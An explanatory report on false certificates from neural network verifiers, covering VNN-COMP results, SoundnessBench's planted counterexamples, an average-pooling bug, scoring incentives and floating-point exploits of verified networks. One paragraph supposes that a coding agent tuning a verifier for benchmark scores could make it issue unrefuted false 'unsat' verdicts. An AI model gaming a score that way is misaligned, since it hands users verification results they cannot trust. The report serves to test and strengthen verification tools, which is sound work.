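At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported "verified" for all 200 robustness queries in a benchmark on two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models. The only other entrant on this benchmark, the overall winner α,β-CROWN, verified 79. Neither tool found a counterexample. After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's results on these networks were unsound.

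*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver. Marabou first computed bounds layer by layer, then passed the query to Gurobi as a list of constraints that any counterexample would have to satisfy. "Infeasible" means that nothing satisfies the constraints, so Marabou reported that answer as "verified". On these networks, Gurobi could return "infeasible" even when counterexamples should have existed. Marabou's developers were still investigating the cause when the report appeared.

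The competition awarded 10 points for a correct verdict and deducted 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers did not know the right answers, so they could penalize a "verified" verdict only if another tool produced a valid counterexample. That was unlikely on this benchmark, because its designers had removed every image for which they could find an adversarial example. The published count of incorrect results therefore has no entry for Marabou. The perfect result earned Marabou 100 points in the overall ranking, where it came second. It would have come fourth without them.

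Some of the 200 verdicts may well have been true, since a faulty argument can still reach a correct conclusion. α,β-CROWN reached the same verdict on 79 of them, but the only evidence for the other 121 was Marabou's own output.

### Comparing tools with each other

Software testers usually need an oracle, a source of correct answers to compare the program's output with. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) describes a tool that tests verifiers without one, using a method called differential testing. The tool generates variations on a network and a specification, runs several verifiers on each, and reports a bug if one verifier's answer differs from the others' or if a verifier crashes.

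Fuzzing, which tests a program on large numbers of generated inputs, has also exposed errors in mature commercial tools. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a fuzzer called Equifuzz, which found several soundness bugs in major equivalence checkers. Chip designers rely on these programs to confirm that a hardware design matches the code it came from, and sometimes approve the design based on the result.

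For neural network verifiers, however, comparing tools works worst on hard queries, where it matters most. Often only one tool finishes, and a timeout provides no second answer to check against the first. Two tools can also agree on a wrong answer because they run the same faulty code.

### Planting a counterexample

SoundnessBench avoids the problem by testing verifiers on networks trained to fail at a point chosen in advance. Any verifier that certifies such a network is wrong, whatever other tools report. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) described the first version, and Zhou and colleagues published the final one in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025.

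Planting a counterexample is difficult because verifiers usually run an attack first. If the attack finds the counterexample, the code that produces proofs never runs. The network therefore has to fail at the chosen point while appearing robust to every attack, and these two goals conflict during training.

The researchers use an invented task because the networks don't have to be good for anything else. Each input is a random list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, randomly assigned one of two labels. The input region is the usual l-infinity ball, with ε set to 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, the researchers generate ten inputs that will have a planted counterexample nearby and ten "clean" inputs that will not. They include the clean inputs so that developers cannot assume every query has a counterexample.

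The planted point goes near the edge of the ball. With ε = 0.5, each of its components differs from the original input's by between 0.49 and 0.5, up or down at random (r = 0.98 in the researchers' notation). The distance between the two points helps because the network must give them different labels. The planted point is also close to one of the ball's corners, and a ball with 25 components has about 33.5 million corners.

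Next, the network has to get this point wrong, but only just. As before, let h be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. For each planted point, the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, includes the term

max(0, h(planted point) + 0.01)

This term reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so it stops pushing the scores apart. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, would keep widening the lead, and the researchers found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. They compared the two losses on four versions of one network type, with five training runs each. On average, cross-entropy left between 0 and 1.2 out of ten counterexamples hidden, while the margin loss left between 5.8 and 10.

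The other part of the loss is adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks by attacking it as it learns. In each of 5,000 training rounds, a PGD attack with up to 150 starting points and 150 steps looks for the input in each ball on which the network does worst, and training then corrects the network there. Adversarial training normally uses only the latest attack, but correcting the network at one point can make it fail again at a point corrected in an earlier round. The researchers therefore train on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds together.

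This window was essential. When it held only the latest perturbation, or the latest ten, no hidden counterexamples survived in any of the four settings. With a window of 100, between 3.6 and 8 out of ten survived on average, and a window of 300 did better in three of the four settings. In an ordinary classifier, repeated training on the same few points can cause overfitting, where the network memorizes its training data and does badly on anything else, but the researchers could ignore that risk here.

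Finally, they attacked the finished networks much harder, using PGD with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and then AutoAttack, a package that combines several attack strategies. They kept a planted counterexample only if none of these attacks found any counterexample in its ball. They kept 206 of the 260 they had planted in 26 networks. Twenty-two networks had at least seven left, but one had none.

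### Why searching fails and proving should not

Take a network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, and suppose that its answer is wrong only inside a small box that extends 0.0005 from the planted point in every direction. This box would take up

(0.0005 / 0.5)^25 = 10^−75

of the region that an attack has to search. The region in a real network may be much larger. Even so, a box one tenth as wide as the ball would fill only one part in 10^25 of it. At a million random tests per second, it would take about 300 billion years on average to land in that box.

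A gradient attack follows the slope of the network's output instead of sampling at random, so it can find even a tiny region of errors if the slope leads there. Adversarial training removes such slopes by correcting the network at each error the attack finds, until the remaining slopes lead to inputs the network gets right.

A valid lower bound on h must hold at every point in the ball, including the planted counterexample, where h is negative. A sound verifier therefore cannot prove a positive bound and return "verified", however large the ball is or however long the verifier runs. It may find the counterexample or run out of time.

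### What the tests found

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, splitting on neurons and splitting on inputs, and included the 2023 and 2024 competition versions of Marabou. The table converts the paper's percentages for each network into numbers of queries and adds them up.

| Verifier | Hidden counterexamples tested | False certificates | Counterexamples found |
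|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 | 11 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | 3 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | 3 |

(PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not process the transformers, which account for 20 queries.)

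The counterexamples were well hidden, since no tool found more than 11. The few successes came partly from attacks that tools run during a proof. For example, α,β-CROWN may attack the small sub-problems it creates when it splits the input region.

All the false certificates from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were on two networks with average pooling. On one of them, both tools "verified" 100% of the queries in both modes, but that was a single query, because only one planted counterexample had survived the filter. The 2024 paper also lists NeuralSAT as having found a counterexample for that query, which can't be right if the tool verified it. The evidence from the other network is much stronger. It had nine queries with planted counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN certified all nine when splitting on neurons and six when splitting on inputs. NeuralSAT certified nine and three.

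No tool found a counterexample for any of those nine queries. PyRAT and Marabou reached no verdict on them, so a comparison of tools would have shown two well-regarded verifiers in agreement and no tool contradicting them. No tool found a counterexample for the queries behind Marabou's 29 false certificates either. In total, the tools issued false certificates on 39 different queries, and no verifier found a counterexample for 38 of them.

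### The average-pooling bug

An average-pooling layer shrinks an image by sliding a small window across it and replacing the values in the window with their average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. The two are often equal, in which case the windows sit side by side. If the stride is smaller, the windows overlap and one value can count toward several averages.

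α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute their bounds, and its code for average pooling assumed that the stride always equals the kernel size. On a layer with a different stride, the library therefore calculated bounds for a different network from the one it had been given.

A simplified case shows how this can produce a false certificate. A layer averages a row of three values, a, b and c, using a window of width 2 and a stride of 1, so it outputs (a + b)/2 and (b + c)/2. If a and c are fixed at 0 and b lies between −1 and 1, the sum of the outputs equals b, so it has the same range. Code that assumes a stride of 2 starts the second window at c, so b counts only toward the first average and the computed sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A specification that requires the sum to stay above −0.7 is false, but this code would certify it.

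The bug also made the tools look stronger than they were. On three of the four average-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN reported all 30 clean queries as verified when splitting on neurons, while PyRAT and Marabou verified none. In an ordinary benchmark, α,β-CROWN would have appeared clearly better. Some of its 30 verdicts may be correct, since nobody knows the right answers for clean queries. On the fourth network, which had the same layer type, neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT issued a false certificate, and α,β-CROWN found seven of the ten hidden counterexamples. Testing only one network of each type could therefore miss a bug like this.

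The bug has a clear cause and is no longer in the library's code. Marabou's errors are harder to explain. The 2023 version certified all ten queries with hidden counterexamples on a network with tanh, a smooth activation function, and 19 of 20 on the two transformers. It also "verified" all 30 clean queries on those three networks, where no other tool proved anything. On these networks, the tool returned "verified" almost regardless of the query, which resembles its 200 out of 200 in the competition.

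The Gurobi problem may explain the transformer results. Zhou and colleagues report the errors on the tanh network without naming a cause. The 2024 version made no mistakes on that network, but it does not accept transformers, so the tests cannot show whether the transformer fault is gone too.

### Adding bugs on purpose

A test that has caught a few real bugs might still miss many others. To measure their test's sensitivity, the researchers deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and made the bugs gradually worse until false certificates appeared. They used four small convolutional networks, with both tools splitting on inputs.

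One of these synthetic bugs makes ranges too narrow. It reduces ε by a fraction α and shrinks each neuron's computed range by the same fraction toward the neuron's value for the original input. (This α is unrelated to the one in α,β-CROWN.) Depending on the network and the tool, the first false certificate appeared once α reached a value between 0.26 and 0.50, and every query received one once α reached a value between 0.31 and 0.75.

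These thresholds are surprisingly high. Every component of a planted counterexample is at least 0.98ε away from the original input, so reducing ε by just over 2% is enough to exclude the planted point from the region the tool examines. Yet tools that reduced ε by 20% certified no queries, probably because the remaining problem was too hard for them to finish in 100 seconds. The test can therefore expose a buggy verifier only if the verifier is strong enough to complete the faulty proof.

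The other synthetic bug makes the tool randomly discard a fraction β of the new sub-problems each time it splits, much like the verifier at the end of the first section that lost one piece of the square. False certificates first appeared when β was between 0.38 and 0.45, and every query had one once β reached a value between 0.40 and 0.46.

A short calculation suggests why the thresholds fall in such a narrow band. If each split turns one sub-problem into two and the bug discards a fraction β of them, an average of 2(1 − β) survive. At β = 0.1 the average is 1.8, so the list of open sub-problems grows almost as fast as in a correct tool, and the run ends in a timeout. At β = 0.5 the average is 1, and the list stops growing even if the tool proves nothing. The verifier therefore prints "verified" only when the bug is close to emptying the list by itself.

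Zhou and colleagues present these experiments as evidence that the benchmark works, and it does catch large bugs. But on these four networks, it would have passed a verifier that lost a third of its sub-problems at every step. Bugs in real tools are also rarely so evenly spread. A bug that drops one particular sub-problem under a rare condition could matter a great deal on one query and have no effect on a thousand others.

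### What passing is worth

Passing SoundnessBench shows only that a verifier issued no false certificate on these 206 queries. This is weaker evidence of soundness when the tool can prove little at all. On 12 of the 26 networks, which contain 112 of the 206 hidden counterexamples, no tool except the 2023 version of Marabou verified even one clean query. These networks are good at exposing a tool that certifies almost everything, as Marabou did, but a tool with a subtler bug would probably time out on them instead of issuing a false certificate.

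PyRAT made no errors, but it verified only 34 of the 240 clean queries it could process. α,β-CROWN verified 90 of 260 when splitting on neurons, although 30 of those came from the average-pooling networks with the bug. A cautious or slow tool has fewer chances to be caught in an error, so a fair reading of a pass has to consider how many proofs succeeded.

The networks are also small and artificial. The largest input has 75 numbers, compared with 150,528 for the large image classifier in the competition. The designers placed the counterexamples near corners and made them barely misclassified, so counterexamples that arise by accident in a network trained on real data may look quite different. The networks can still expose an error in how a tool handles average pooling, because that error doesn't depend on what the network is for. They are less likely to expose bugs that only appear at scale,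 such as a fault in how a tool manages memory or a very long list of sub-problems.

Some of these tests come from people who have also worked on a competing verifier. Two of the researchers behind SoundnessBench, Huan Zhang and Zhouxing Shi, were on the α,β-CROWN team in 2023, and Zhang was one of its leaders, according to Brix and colleagues. The same team proposed the transformer benchmark on which Marabou failed, and it has since entered versions of SoundnessBench in the competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and Ladner and colleagues.

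This overlap doesn't weaken the bug reports, because anyone can run a network on its planted counterexample and confirm that the certificate was false. The researchers also reported a bug in their own tool. But the overlap could affect coverage, because the designers decide which layers and activation functions to include, and people tend to include what their own tool supports. A benchmark from a rival team would probably test different features.

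### Other ways to know the answer in advance

A tester could also take ordinary queries with easy counterexamples and switch off the verifier's attack, which forces the tool to attempt a proof. This takes much less work than training special networks, but it requires control over the tool's internals, which outsiders may not have with closed-source programs such as PyRAT. Some tools also run further attacks during branch and bound, which the tester would have to switch off too. The method also tests a configuration that nobody uses in practice, whereas hidden counterexamples test the whole tool as shipped.

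*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* introduces ReluSplitter, a program that makes existing queries harder without changing the network's output for any input. It turns stable neurons into unstable ones, which gives the verifier more cases to split. The correct verdict stays the same, so if one tool can settle the easy version, the tester knows the answer to the hard one. The method has a weakness for catching false certificates. Because the outputs are unchanged, a counterexample that was easy to find before is likely to remain easy to find, and the verifier's opening attack may return "sat" before any proof begins.

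*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* constructs networks that are mathematically proven to be robust, so the specification is known to hold. These networks complement SoundnessBench, whose clean queries have no known answer. A verifier that reports a violation on a provably robust network is wrong, and if it times out, the tester knows that a proof was possible. The framework exposed the bug described at the end of the first section and several problems in how verifiers handle numerical tolerances.

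### From a wrong verdict to its cause

After a tester catches a false certificate, someone still has to find the bug. The query that triggered it may involve thousands of neurons, almost all of them irrelevant to the error. Programmers handle this with delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing input one at a time for as long as the failure persists. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) applied the idea to neural network verifiers.

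DelBugV starts with a query on which two verifiers disagree. One of them must have answered "sat" and supplied an input, so running the network on that input shows which tool is wrong. DelBugV then simplifies the network while trying to preserve its output on that input. The example network from the first section shows how the main simplification works:

y = 1.9 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

At the counterexample (1, 0), both neurons are active, so DelBugV would replace each ReLU with its active case. This leaves the network y = 1.9 − 2·x1, which has no hidden neurons and still outputs −0.1 at (1, 0). DelBugV then runs both verifiers again. If their results still differ, it keeps the smaller network. Otherwise, it undoes the step and tries another. It can also merge pairs of neurons within a layer.

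The researchers tried this on 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, 11 of which involved ACAS Xu networks. The networks shrank by 96.8% on average. One went from 1,306 neurons to 11, and the ACAS Xu networks went from 310 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, to between 6 and 13, which is small enough for a developer to work through by hand.

DelBugV can't discover a false certificate, because it needs a failure to start from. It can work with a single verifier only when that verifier returns an invalid counterexample. For a false "verified" verdict it needs a second tool that gives the right answer, and on hard queries there may not be one. Elsaleh and Katz also note that after some simplification, the faulty verifier could be right and the reference tool wrong. They consider this unlikely and suggest using several reference tools to guard against it.

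A planted counterexample could solve both problems. After each simplification, the developer would only need to run the smaller network on the planted input. If the output still violated the specification, a "verified" verdict would be false, and the developer wouldn't need a second verifier to confirm that.

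## How often do current verifiers give wrong answers?

The largest public record of verifier errors comes from the yearly competition, VNN-COMP. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on up to 3,373 queries in the regular track, and Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 incorrect answers. This total is a poor measure of how often verifiers certify faulty networks. One tool accounts for 955 of the errors, and in most of those cases it had probably found a real violation but submitted an invalid counterexample because of a bug in its output. The count also includes a false certificate only if another tool refutes it.

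### What a guess is worth

As in 2023, a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150, while a timeout or an "unknown" scores zero. If a team believes that its verdict is right with probability p, answering beats staying silent when

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0

This holds for p above 150/160, or 93.75%, so a tool can gain points by guessing whenever its guess is more likely than that to be right.

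A team needs even less confidence to gain from guessing "unsat". The verdict counts as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample, so the team's expected score depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that a counterexample exists and, if one does, a 25% chance that another tool would find it. The risk of a penalty is then 5%, and the guess is worth 10 × 0.95 − 150 × 0.05 = 2 points on average, although the team is only 80% confident that the verdict is right.

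The final ranking further weakens the penalty for wrong answers. On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive points in proportion to their raw totals, but a negative total counts as zero. Agate, the tool with the output bug, had a raw total of −97,530 on the chatbot benchmark, so it scored zero there and kept its points from the other benchmarks.

Based on the published tables, a program that printed "unsat" for every query would have scored roughly 477 points, ahead of two of the thirteen real entrants. No tool found a counterexample on four of the benchmarks, which had 484 queries in total, so the program would have received 100 points for each of those benchmarks. It would have gained about 77 more on two benchmarks where violations are rare.

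One of those two was SobolBox, the tool that relies on sampling. It earned credit for 204 "unsat" verdicts, which accounted for about half of its 450.8 points. The sampling worked well on small problems such as ACAS Xu, where SobolBox reported "unsat" for 115 queries and other tools proved all of those verdicts.

SobolBox's two errors were on image generators that should draw a vehicle at a requested distance. It answered all 21 of these queries, but other tools found two more counterexamples than it did. SobolBox reports a violation only after running the network on the input in question, so the errors were most likely false "unsat" verdicts. Because of them, it lost its entire score on that benchmark. Still, about 99% of its "unsat" verdicts stood, well above the 93.75% accuracy beyond which guessing raises a tool's expected score.

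A similar question applies to NNV, because its conformal prediction mode gives only probabilistic guarantees. The results give only a total for each tool's "unsat" verdicts, so they don't show how many of NNV's 1,028, if any, came from that mode.

### What counts as a counterexample

Since the penalties depend on counterexamples, the organisers need a precise rule for accepting one. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small margin, to account for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the limits changes the question, so two contradictory answers could both be correct.

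For example, if the constant in the small network from the first section is set to 2.00005, the lowest output on the square is 0.00005, so the specification y > 0 holds. If the tolerance lets x1 reach 1.0001, the output there is −0.00015, which looks like a violation. One tool could prove the specification while another reported that point as a counterexample, and the organisers would have had to accept both answers.

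In 2026 they allowed no tolerance on the input. They run the network on the submitted input in a fixed software environment and sort the result into one of three classes:

| Submitted input | Output in the reference run | Points | Can refute another tool's "unsat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the region | breaks the condition exactly | 10 | yes |
| inside the region | misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
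| any other case | | −150 | no |

The middle class protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the reference run. In the example, a tool that submits the input (1, 0), which produces an output of 0.00005, receives full points, and so does a tool that proves the specification.

Verifiers seem to have earned credit for contradictory answers to the same query at least once. On a new adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 queries, α,β-CROWN earned credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each earned credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query must have both a credited proof and a credited counterexample. No tool received a penalty on this benchmark, which under the rules can only mean a near miss. The competition does not determine which answer is right.

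### One language for specifications

A verifier can also issue a false certificate by checking the wrong specification. If the constant in the example is exactly 2, the lowest output is 0, so y ≥ 0 holds but y > 0 fails. A tool that treats y > 0 as y ≥ 0 would correctly prove the second inequality but wrongly certify the first.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, made this kind of error more likely because it had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser (the program component that reads a specification). Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict type rules, and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

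It also has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each query means. This was difficult to provide because ONNX, the standard file format for the networks, has no such definition. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) solves this by listing the minimum that any network format must provide and defining the meaning of a query in terms of that. A query's meaning is then exact, provided that everyone agrees on what the network computes.

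Adoption of the new version was quick but incomplete. Every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions, and tools fell back on the old one when they could not parse something in the new one. SobolBox accepts only version 1.0. Agate used its own parser, which could not handle strict inequalities. The organisers want to drop the old version next year.

### The errors of 2026

The table gives the results for the regular track. "Credited" means a verdict earned points, which for "unsat" only means nobody refuted it.

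| Tool (in order of rank) | "Sat" credited | "Unsat" credited | Incorrect | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 | |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 | chatbot 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 0 | |
| CORA | 898 | 878 | 1 | logic formulas |
| Bright | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 | |
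| n2v | 1,045 | 632 | 0 | |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 | logic formulas |
| ACT | 759 | 799 | 10 | distorted digits 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| nnenum | 695 | 683 | 58 | chatbot 54, four others |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 2 | image generators |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks |

The organisers' error count, titled "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", combines false certificates with invalid or missing counterexamples (CEs). These are very different failures for anyone relying on a verifier, because running the network once exposes an invalid counterexample but not a false certificate.

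Agate's errors were almost certainly of the harmless type. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes them to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and the error counts fit his explanation. On the benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, other tools found counterexamples to 17 queries and proved the other 45. Agate has 17 errors and no proofs there. It is very unlikely that a tool would issue false certificates for exactly the 17 queries with counterexamples and certify none of the other 45. Agate's error count also matches the number of known counterexamples on several other benchmarks, including one with 12 and another with 8.

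Without Agate, 180 errors remain among about 24,300 answers, or 0.7%. Most of them are hard to classify. A penalty on a query that other tools have proved points to a bad counterexample, but a penalty on a query with a known violation could be for either a bad counterexample or a false certificate. NeuralSAT's 94 errors may therefore include many false certificates or none. The organisers have published each tool's answers, so NeuralSAT's developers can check which type each error was. If NeuralSAT had timed out on those queries instead, it would have finished third rather than fourth.

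Edoardo Manino designed the logic benchmark to test verifiers, and its correct answers are known. It contains 100 networks, each translated from a random logical formula. A network has a counterexample exactly when its formula can be made true, which is the case for half of them. Four tools got all 100 right. SuperSimple got 14 wrong, all on formulas that can be made true. A valid counterexample for these networks needs every input to be exactly 0 or 1, so a search that stops slightly short of those values would return an invalid one. That may explain the errors, although the table would look the same if SuperSimple had falsely certified that no counterexample exists.

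Of the 180 errors, 140 come from the chatbot benchmark. A wrong "unsat" was almost certain to be noticed there, because the benchmark has 662 queries with known counterexamples and SuperSimple's basic attack found all of them. The high count therefore doesn't mean that chatbots are especially hard to verify. Most errors found in the competition are in places where counterexamples are plentiful and easy to find, and a user could have caught those errors with an ordinary attack.

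### Hidden counterexamples in the competition

The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has 60 queries on two networks. Seven tools appear in its results.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
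| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, no tool found more than 11 of the 206 hidden counterexamples. In the newer tests, α,β-CROWN found 45 in a single benchmark. The new networks may be easier, but developers have also had two years to improve the tools' searches.

That success matters for the scoring because the competition doesn't yet use planted counterexamples as the correct answers, so a tool still has to find them. If they had been as hard to find as in the original tests, tools would have earned 10 points for each false certificate on these queries. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers in future.

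NeuralSAT made eight errors. Five tools each proved 14 queries, probably the same 14, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the other 46. If so, NeuralSAT's errors must be among those 46, where it either certified a faulty network or submitted a bad counterexample. The average-pooling bug that affected it in the earlier tests can't be responsible, since the new networks have no average-pooling layers.

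### Two hundred out of two hundred, again

The error count leaves out the most suspicious result of 2026. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received credit for verifying all 200 queries on the small vision transformers. α,β-CROWN came second with 123 proofs, and nobody found a counterexample. Marabou had the same perfect result on this benchmark in 2023.

ACT was far weaker on other problems. It proved 35 queries on a set of larger image classifiers where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and only one of the 50 provable logic formulas. It would therefore be surprising if ACT had solved the hardest transformer queries when no other tool could, though some or all of its verdicts may still be true. The benchmark's designers warn that the filtered benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, and they refer readers to SoundnessBench.

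ACT includes a check against this kind of fault. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds, and any value outside the bounds reveals a bug. But this check can only catch bounds that exclude a value from the sample runs. It wouldn't detect a sub-problem the tool had lost or a specification the tool had misread.

ACT got 100 of its 650.3 points from the 200 verdicts, which also reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark from 100 to 61.5. The ranking would have been the same without them, but a user who picked a verifier for transformers from this table would pick ACT.

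Other benchmark designers make errors easier to detect. For the larger image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to help expose unsound tools.

### A verifier written by an AI model

Vibecheck came second in both tracks with no listed errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", the usual term for software made by telling an AI model what you want. Both are experts, and Bak helps organise the competition. Their group's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh with 58 errors.

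Vibecheck is a remarkable feat of engineering. It settled 3,108 queries in the regular track, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 and builds on years of published research. Vibecheck beat every other tool by a wide margin.

The clean error record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the competition can expose a false certificate only where another tool has a counterexample. Vibecheck found 1,161 counterexamples itself. The benchmark totals show at least 22 more queries on which another tool found one and Vibecheck did not, and Vibecheck certified none of these. But 14 of the 22 come from a traffic-sign benchmark on which no tool proved anything, so a wrong proof was unlikely there. That leaves about eight queries that really tested Vibecheck for false certificates, compared with the 1,947 it certified.

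This applies even more to α,β-CROWN, which missed almost none of the counterexamples that other tools found. Because the competition relies on stronger tools to check weaker ones, it can do very little to check the strongest.

Two other observations count in Vibecheck's favor. α,β-CROWN, a separate program, proved at least as many queries as Vibecheck on every benchmark in the regular track, so it probably also proved most of the queries that Vibecheck certified. Vibecheck also left 109 queries unanswered on the four benchmarks where nobody found a counterexample and a false "unsat" would not have been penalized. A tool that certified almost everything, as Marabou did on some networks, would not leave so many queries unanswered.

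Agreement between the two verifiers is still not fully independent evidence, because Vibecheck borrows techniques from α,β-CROWN and both can call Gurobi, the commercial solver behind Marabou's false certificates in 2023. Wehbe and Bak also describe their branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new", so users can't assume anyone else has examined the method.

Using a coding agent to build a verifier adds a further risk. An agent that revises the verifier until its benchmark scores rise could make it return false "unsat" verdicts, because the scoring rewards any "unsat" that is not refuted. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened with Vibecheck, but the scores alone could not rule it out. The organisers' long-term aim of requiring a checkable proof for each "unsat" would help, because the same check would apply whether or not an AI wrote the verifier.

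Verifiers that are cheap to build could also make other verifiers easier to test, by providing a second result to compare against, which is often missing on hard queries. If a small team can now build a competitive verifier in two months, developers could commission one just to look for disagreements with their main tool. It would be most useful if it shared neither code nor solver with that tool.

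## Can rounding errors make a verifier certify an unsafe network?

Two verifiers that share no code can still go wrong in the same way, because both round the numbers they compute with. The proofs behind bound propagation and branch and bound are about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but a computer keeps only a fixed number of digits at each step. On an ordinary network, the resulting errors are usually too small to change a verdict unless it was already extremely close. However, someone can deliberately design a network that makes these errors much larger.

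### Floating-point numbers

Nearly all networks and verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers in a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. Single precision, a common format for running networks, takes 32 bits and keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about 7 decimal ones. Double precision takes 64 bits and keeps 53, or about 16 decimal digits. If a result needs more digits, as even 0.1 does because its binary expansion never ends, the processor normally rounds it to the nearest number it can store.

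Single precision can store every whole number up to 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but it cannot store 16,777,217. Working from left to right, a processor therefore gets

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0

because it rounds the first sum back to 2^24 and loses the 1. Double precision has enough digits and gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the order is 2^24 − 2^24 + 1. (Double precision fails in the same way at 2^53.)

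Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the sum, although it makes no difference for real numbers. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and software libraries add them in different orders to save time.

In single precision, one rounding normally changes a result by at most 0.00000006 of its size. The error becomes a problem when large numbers cancel, because it remains and may be larger than the correct result.

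### A correct theorem and a wrong bound

Suppose that a verifier has to prove h > 0, and that its method gives this lower bound for h:

−2^24 − 1 + 2^24 + 0.5

The exact value is −0.5, which does not prove the specification. In single precision, the sum of the first two terms rounds to −2^24, adding the third gives 0, and the final result is 0.5. The verifier takes 0.5 as a lower bound on h and prints "verified". A positive lower bound does prove the specification, but the program never computed a valid one.

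A small rounding error can have a large effect because verifiers make yes-or-no decisions along the way. MIPVerify, the mixed-integer tool by Tjeng and colleagues, first computes a range for each neuron's input. If the upper bound is not positive, the tool replaces the neuron with a constant zero. If rounding lowers a slightly positive upper bound to zero, the tool drops the neuron's active case from the query, and no later step restores it.

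The general-purpose solvers inside many verifiers round too. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot gave the solver Gurobi six equations in six unknown angles. They compared its answer with that of IBEX, a solver that returns small boxes, each guaranteed to contain a true solution. For three of the six angles, Gurobi's value lay outside the closest box. The gaps were only about 10^−14, and the equations contained sines and cosines instead of ReLUs, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often such errors matter for networks.

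### Finding the edge of a proof

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) distinguishes two attackers. The first can choose the network's inputs but cannot change the network. The second can also supply the network, for example to a company that uses a verifier to decide which outside networks to accept.

To play the first attacker, they trained two small classifiers to resist attacks, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. MIPVerify proved robustness for 94.63% of the digits at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of the photographs at ε = 2/255. The researchers then picked 32 certified images from each dataset at random. Most certified images are poor targets because the proof holds with room to spare, so they altered each image until the proof held only just:

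1. They dimmed the image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. MIPVerify checked one factor after another until they had an image that it certified and a slightly darker one that it did not. The two factors differed by less than 0.0000001.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the point in the certified region where the network came closest to an error.
3. They made tiny random changes to patches of that image, ran the real network on each version, and kept the changes that brought it closer to an error. Every version stayed inside the certified region.

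The third step works because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, such small changes would barely affect the scores, but the researchers found that the computed scores jump irregularly, even when no neuron switches between active and inactive.

They ran the networks in PyTorch, a standard library, using five different programs for the convolutional layers. All five implement the same formula but carry out the arithmetic differently. The table shows the number of images, out of 32, for which they found a misclassified input that MIPVerify had ruled out.

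| Program | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
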